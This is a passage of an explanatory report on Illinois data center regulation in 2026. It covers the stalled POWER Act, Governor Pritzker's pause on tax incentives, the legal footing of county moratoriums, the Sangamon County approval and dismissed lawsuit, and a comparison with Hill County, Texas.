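The bill had four House hearings in the spring but did not pass before the session's May 31 deadline. Representative Carol Ammons of Urbana, a sponsor who chairs the House energy committee, said lawmakers needed at least one more hearing. Hytrek (2026) reported in June that lawmakers had held no formal negotiations during the session. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had testified that the bill would significantly hinder economic development. The Daily Yonder's *Illinois is 'not quite ready' to pass data center regulations* (2026) reports that seven in ten residents support the bill, so public opinion was apparently not the obstacle.

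### Pritzker's pause on tax incentives

Illinois has offered tax breaks to data centers since 2019. As of the state's 2024 report, at least 27 had received incentives worth an estimated $983 million over their lifetimes. Governor J. B. Pritzker asked lawmakers in February 2026 to suspend the program, but they adjourned without doing so.

On June 5, Pritzker paused new data center incentives without the legislature. According to Kapos (2026), in *Pritzker hits pause on Illinois data center subsidies*, the state's commerce department would stop processing new incentive agreements, but those signed before July 1 would stand. Climate Jobs Illinois, a coalition of labor unions, called the decision "shortsighted" and said other states would get the investment and jobs. Union pressure had already helped defeat the pause in the legislature, where many Democrats depend on labor support. Unions and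 environmental groups had split the same way at the Logan and Champaign county boards.

Pritzker's pause affects tax breaks and does not stop anyone from building. Illinois Times reported that CyrusOne's data center in Sangamon County would qualify for at least $31.25 million in state tax breaks, which equals the state's 6.25 percent sales tax on the project's announced cost of $500 million. The same percentage of Hut 8's $5 billion would be about $312 million, although some of that spending, such as construction wages, would not be taxable. It is unclear whether either company signed an agreement before July 1.

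Companies can still ask local governments for help. Champaign County's board promised in October not to provide any itself, but most local governments have made no such promise.

### What the governor would and wouldn't do about moratoriums

Governor Pritzker said on June 22 that he was not against data centers as long as developers paid for their own power. According to the headline of Stapleton (2026), *Gov Pritzker open to ‘fair’ data center development, OKs local moratoriums*, he also accepts local moratoriums, but the article does not quote him on that point. Four days earlier, Bradley Hauge had told Logan County's board that its moratorium was not binding. Pritzker's approval could not have made it binding, because a governor has no role in county zoning and cannot excuse a county from holding a hearing.

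In September, Mayor Brandon Johnson proposed a data center moratorium for Chicago. Governor Pritzker then said he would not pursue a statewide one and was waiting for lawmakers to pass a bill after the November election (Stapleton, 2026, *Gov Pritzker Isn’t Pursuing Data Moratorium In Illinois*). Chicago has home rule, so Johnson's proposal would not face the same legal limits as a pause in Logan or Champaign County.

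Pritzker left any pause to local governments, including counties with few staff and part-time boards. Supporters of the POWER Act objected to this. The Rev. Darnell Tingle of United Congregations of Metro East, a group from the Illinois side of the St. Louis area, told a rally in May that communities had to respond "one city at a time, one village at a time." He wanted protection for everyone, including towns without many lawyers.

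### The veto session ends without a bill

Illinois lawmakers return each fall for a short veto session, in which they can also pass new bills. In mid-October, Pritzker acknowledged disagreements but expected a data center bill to be ready for the session (Talamonti, 2026, *Disagreement remains over data center legislation*). By November 6, the House majority leader thought early January was more likely (Talamonti, 2026, *House leader ‘hoping’ to pass data center bill in January*).

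The session opened on November 17, and supporters of the bill rallied in Springfield the next day. Negotiations then broke down. *Data center inaction* (Doughterty, 2026) reported on December 2 that talks would continue after the session. By then Villivalam was sponsoring a second bill, which environmental advocates called the "skinny" data center bill, presumably because it would do less.

Gopal (2026) reports in *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* that January's lame duck session is the last chance to pass the POWER Act. Unfinished bills expire when a new legislature takes office on January 13, 2027. Sponsors could reintroduce the bill, but it would have to start over.

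Waiting until January reduces the number of votes the sponsors need for a bill to take effect immediately. Under the Illinois Constitution, a bill that passes after May 31 cannot take effect before the following June 1 unless three fifths of each chamber vote for it, which means 71 votes in the House and 36 in the Senate. From January 1, ordinary majorities of 60 in the House and 30 in the Senate are enough.

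Champaign County's moratorium expires in April 2027. If lawmakers pass the bill in January, it could take effect before then. If they pass nothing, the county will have to finish its own rules without knowing what the state will require.

### Where the state has already overruled counties

Illinois has limited county control of wind and solar farms since January 2023, under section 5-12020 of the Counties Code. A county may still set standards for large wind and solar farms, hold a hearing and issue the permit. But its standards may not be stricter than the state's, and it must approve a project that meets them.

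The 2023 law did not let a county require a solar farm to stand more than 150 feet from a neighbor's house. Champaign County's draft rules would require 1,000 feet for large data centers. Counties also may not prohibit wind or solar farms, "permanently or temporarily," in districts zoned for farming or industry. A county therefore could not adopt a one-year moratorium on solar farms like the one Champaign County adopted for data centers, even if it held every required hearing.

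A county can have less power over a large solar farm than over a data center that uses far less land. Ford County's *Regarding the Special Use Permit Application* (2024) concerns a 135-megawatt solar farm on about 1,257 acres just north of Champaign County. If such a project meets the state's standards, the county has to approve it. Hut 8 says its data center would cover 50 acres, and Logan County's board could refuse it. The state overrode counties on solar because it wanted more renewable electricity and some counties were blocking it. The difference would be hard to justify if saving farmland were the only goal.

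Battery storage came under similar rules on June 1, 2026. A court enforced the solar rules in March, when it ordered Grundy County to issue permits.

None of the POWER Act's reported provisions would do this for data centers. The Senate version, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB4016* (2026), would, however, require counties and municipalities to adopt an automated permit system for home solar by July 1, 2027, and would let people sue those that didn't.

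The wind and solar law limits what a county may demand. The POWER Act appears to set only minimum standards for data centers, so a county could still ask for more or refuse the project. Opponents who want statewide standards could lose that power if lawmakers added one sentence to the final bill requiring counties to approve every data center that met the state's standards. The bill would then protect water and electric bills but end local control over where data centers go. Developers and unions would have good reason to ask for such a sentence in exchange for their support, although neither is known to have done so.

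### Morgan County's pause without zoning

On October 26, Morgan County's three commissioners voted unanimously to extend their data center moratorium by six months. WLDS's *Six Month Moratorium Extension for Data Centers* (2026) reports that the commissioners planned to hold public meetings and bring in experts to help set rules. Chairman Mike Wankel also wanted to know what direction the state would give after the veto session, but the state gave none.

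Morgan County, west of Springfield, appears to have no traditional countywide zoning. If so, Hauge's objection to Logan's moratorium would not apply there, because the commissioners had no zoning ordinance to amend and therefore needed no ZBA hearing.

A county without home rule needs a state statute to authorize whatever it does. The Counties Code lets a county adopt zoning for the first time only after a zoning commission has drafted it and held hearings. A county that hasn't done this can't easily claim the zoning power as the basis for a moratorium. The wind and solar law lets counties without formal zoning set standards for those projects, which suggests that the legislature thought they needed permission. No similar statute for data centers is known.

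A developer could therefore argue that Morgan County had no power to impose its moratorium. The county might answer that it has authority over roads, building safety or public health. A pause limited to permits under one of those powers would be easier to defend. The county could also adopt zoning, which would take time but would give later rules a stronger legal basis. No lawsuit against the moratorium is known.

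### Woodford and Tazewell

Woodford County, north of Logan and Champaign, approved a six-month moratorium on data center applications in August. It runs through February 2027, and the county can extend it for another six months. Board member Blake Parsons supported it but said he was "not a proponent of prohibition" (Ponpa, 2026, *Tazewell County revisits data center ordinance; Woodford County passes moratorium*). He compared building data centers to the space race and wanted the county to judge each application separately.

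The board planned public hearings during the moratorium, but it is unclear whether the ZBA held one on the moratorium itself before the vote. If it didn't, a developer could make the same objection that Hut 8 made in Logan County, and a later hearing on permanent rules would not make up for the missing one. If the moratorium was invalid, the board's option to extend it would be too, since the option is part of the same measure.

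Earlier in the year, the board of neighboring Tazewell County amended its zoning code to prohibit any land use that the code doesn't explicitly allow. The code doesn't list data centers, so the state's attorney assured board members that nobody could build one while they were writing an ordinance. The board also told its zoning office not to accept petitions for data centers in the meantime.

The ban on unlisted uses is an ordinary zoning rule and should hold if the county adopted it through a proper hearing. The order to the zoning office is more vulnerable because it looks much more like Logan's moratorium. If a developer asked the county to add data centers to the code or to rezone land, the office would have to turn the request away without a hearing. Under the Park Ridge and Lombard decisions, a judge might well refuse to enforce that order, but the developer would win only the right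 to have the board consider the request.

The state's attorney's explanation did not reassure Tazewell residents. Board member Eric Stahl said in August that they found it "a little vague" and that he wanted a formal moratorium of three or six months so that everyone would know nothing was going to happen. Legally, a formal moratorium might add little to the code amendment, and it could even be weaker if the board, hurrying to calm people down, passed it without a hearing.

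### Sangamon County approves a data center

Sangamon County, which includes Springfield, used its zoning power to approve a data center. CyrusOne, a Dallas company, requested a conditional use permit to build a 634-megawatt facility on about 280 acres of agriculturally zoned farmland in Talkington Township. Illinois Times reported that the county's ZBA voted 5–0 on February 19 to support the request. Opponents raised concerns about noise and prime farmland.

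The county board postponed the matter in March and took it up again in April before a crowd of about 700. Sangamon Reporter's *County Board Approves Data Center Zoning* estimated that slightly more than half the crowd favored the project. A motion to delay the vote a second time failed, and the board approved the permit 17–10. CyrusOne had proposed about $19 million in local contributions, including money for fire districts, water projects and school programs.

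The site is close to Morgan County and less than ten miles from Waverly, a city in that county. Morgan County's moratorium could not affect a project across the county line, and Waverly residents could not vote for the board that approved the project. Some residents near the site went to court instead.

### Why the judge dismissed the residents' suit

The residents sued on July 6. Raju (2026), in *Residents sue to stop Sangamon County data center*, reported that they alleged technical errors and relied on the state law that allows judges to review county zoning decisions. They also challenged the ordinance behind the permit, a two-page measure that first allowed data centers in Sangamon County in July 2025. They claimed that it was inconsistent with the county's comprehensive plan and zoning scheme, according to Springfield Business Journal. The county replied that it had followed the proper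 procedures.

At the hearing on whether to dismiss the case, the county's lawyers went further and argued that the county could "value economic development more than the potential for a little bit of pollution," as Raju (2026) reported in *Judge weighs data center lawsuit’s future*. The wording was blunt, but the argument fits the deference that Illinois courts give to county zoning decisions.

Circuit Judge Adam Giganti dismissed the suit on November 6, before trial. He ruled that county officials had approved the permit through an open process, according to WLDS's *Sangamon County data center lawsuit dismissed* (2026). He also wrote that the board has "the authority to regulate issues including zoning, public health and building safety" (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses county's first data center lawsuit*). The dismissal was "with prejudice," so the residents can't file the same claims again.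 They can appeal, normally within 30 days, but no appeal is known.

The ruling is consistent with the 2021 decision on Logan County's limestone quarry. Both counties had held hearings, so neither decision shows that a county can skip them, as Logan's board did with its moratorium. A circuit judge's ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

Giganti's reasoning could also help opponents of data centers, because the deference that protected Sangamon's approval should protect a county's refusal too. If Logan County's board held the required hearings and then refused Hut 8, the company would have to show that the refusal was arbitrary. That would be hard if the board had real evidence about noise or the loss of farmland.

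### Hill County, Texas, where the dispute was about power

In May 2026, Hill County, a rural county in North Texas, approved a moratorium of up to one year on data center construction in its unincorporated areas. The vote was 3–2, according to *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), a notice from K&L Gates, a law firm that advises developers.

RCM Hill, a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres there, sued the county in federal court on May 27 for $100 million. Like Hut 8, it was worried about connecting to the power grid, and it said the moratorium could keep it from meeting the state's requirements for a connection. In early June the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium. They replaced it with a checklist that developers must complete, as Goldenstein reported in The Texas Tribune.

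RCM Hill mainly argued that Hill County had no authority to impose any moratorium. Texas counties, like Illinois counties without home rule, have only the powers that state law gives them. But Texas generally leaves zoning to cities, while Illinois also gives it to counties. If the company was right, a hearing could not have saved Hill County's moratorium, because the county would still have lacked the power to impose it. Logan County, by contrast, had the power to regulate data centers but, in Hauge's view, used it in the wrong way.

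The company also claimed that the moratorium had taken its property without compensation. That claim explains the size of the demand, but it was probably weaker than the argument about authority, given the Lake Tahoe decision and the moratorium's one-year limit.

K&L Gates said the county's quick retreat "appears to validate" the argument that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects. The retreat is weaker evidence than this suggests, because no court had ruled by then and a small county facing a $100 million claim might give up a moratorium it had a fair chance of defending. The firm also noted that the county's authority to require the checklist was in question.

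The table separates the legal objection in each dispute from what happened to it.

| County | Main objection | How far it went | Could the county fix the problem itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan | The board skipped the ZBA hearing on its moratorium | Hut 8 threatened to sue, and the state's attorney agreed with its objection; no lawsuit | Yes, by holding a hearing and voting again |
| Hill | The county had no power to impose a moratorium | A developer sued; the county rescinded before any ruling | No, if the objection was right; only the state could grant the power |
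| Sangamon | The county made errors in approving a data center | Residents sued; a judge dismissed the case | It didn't need to, because the approval stood |

Hill County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the county's governing body, still considered the moratorium a success. He said that some of the less desirable projects had left the county while it was in force, and that officials had learned of others that were coming.
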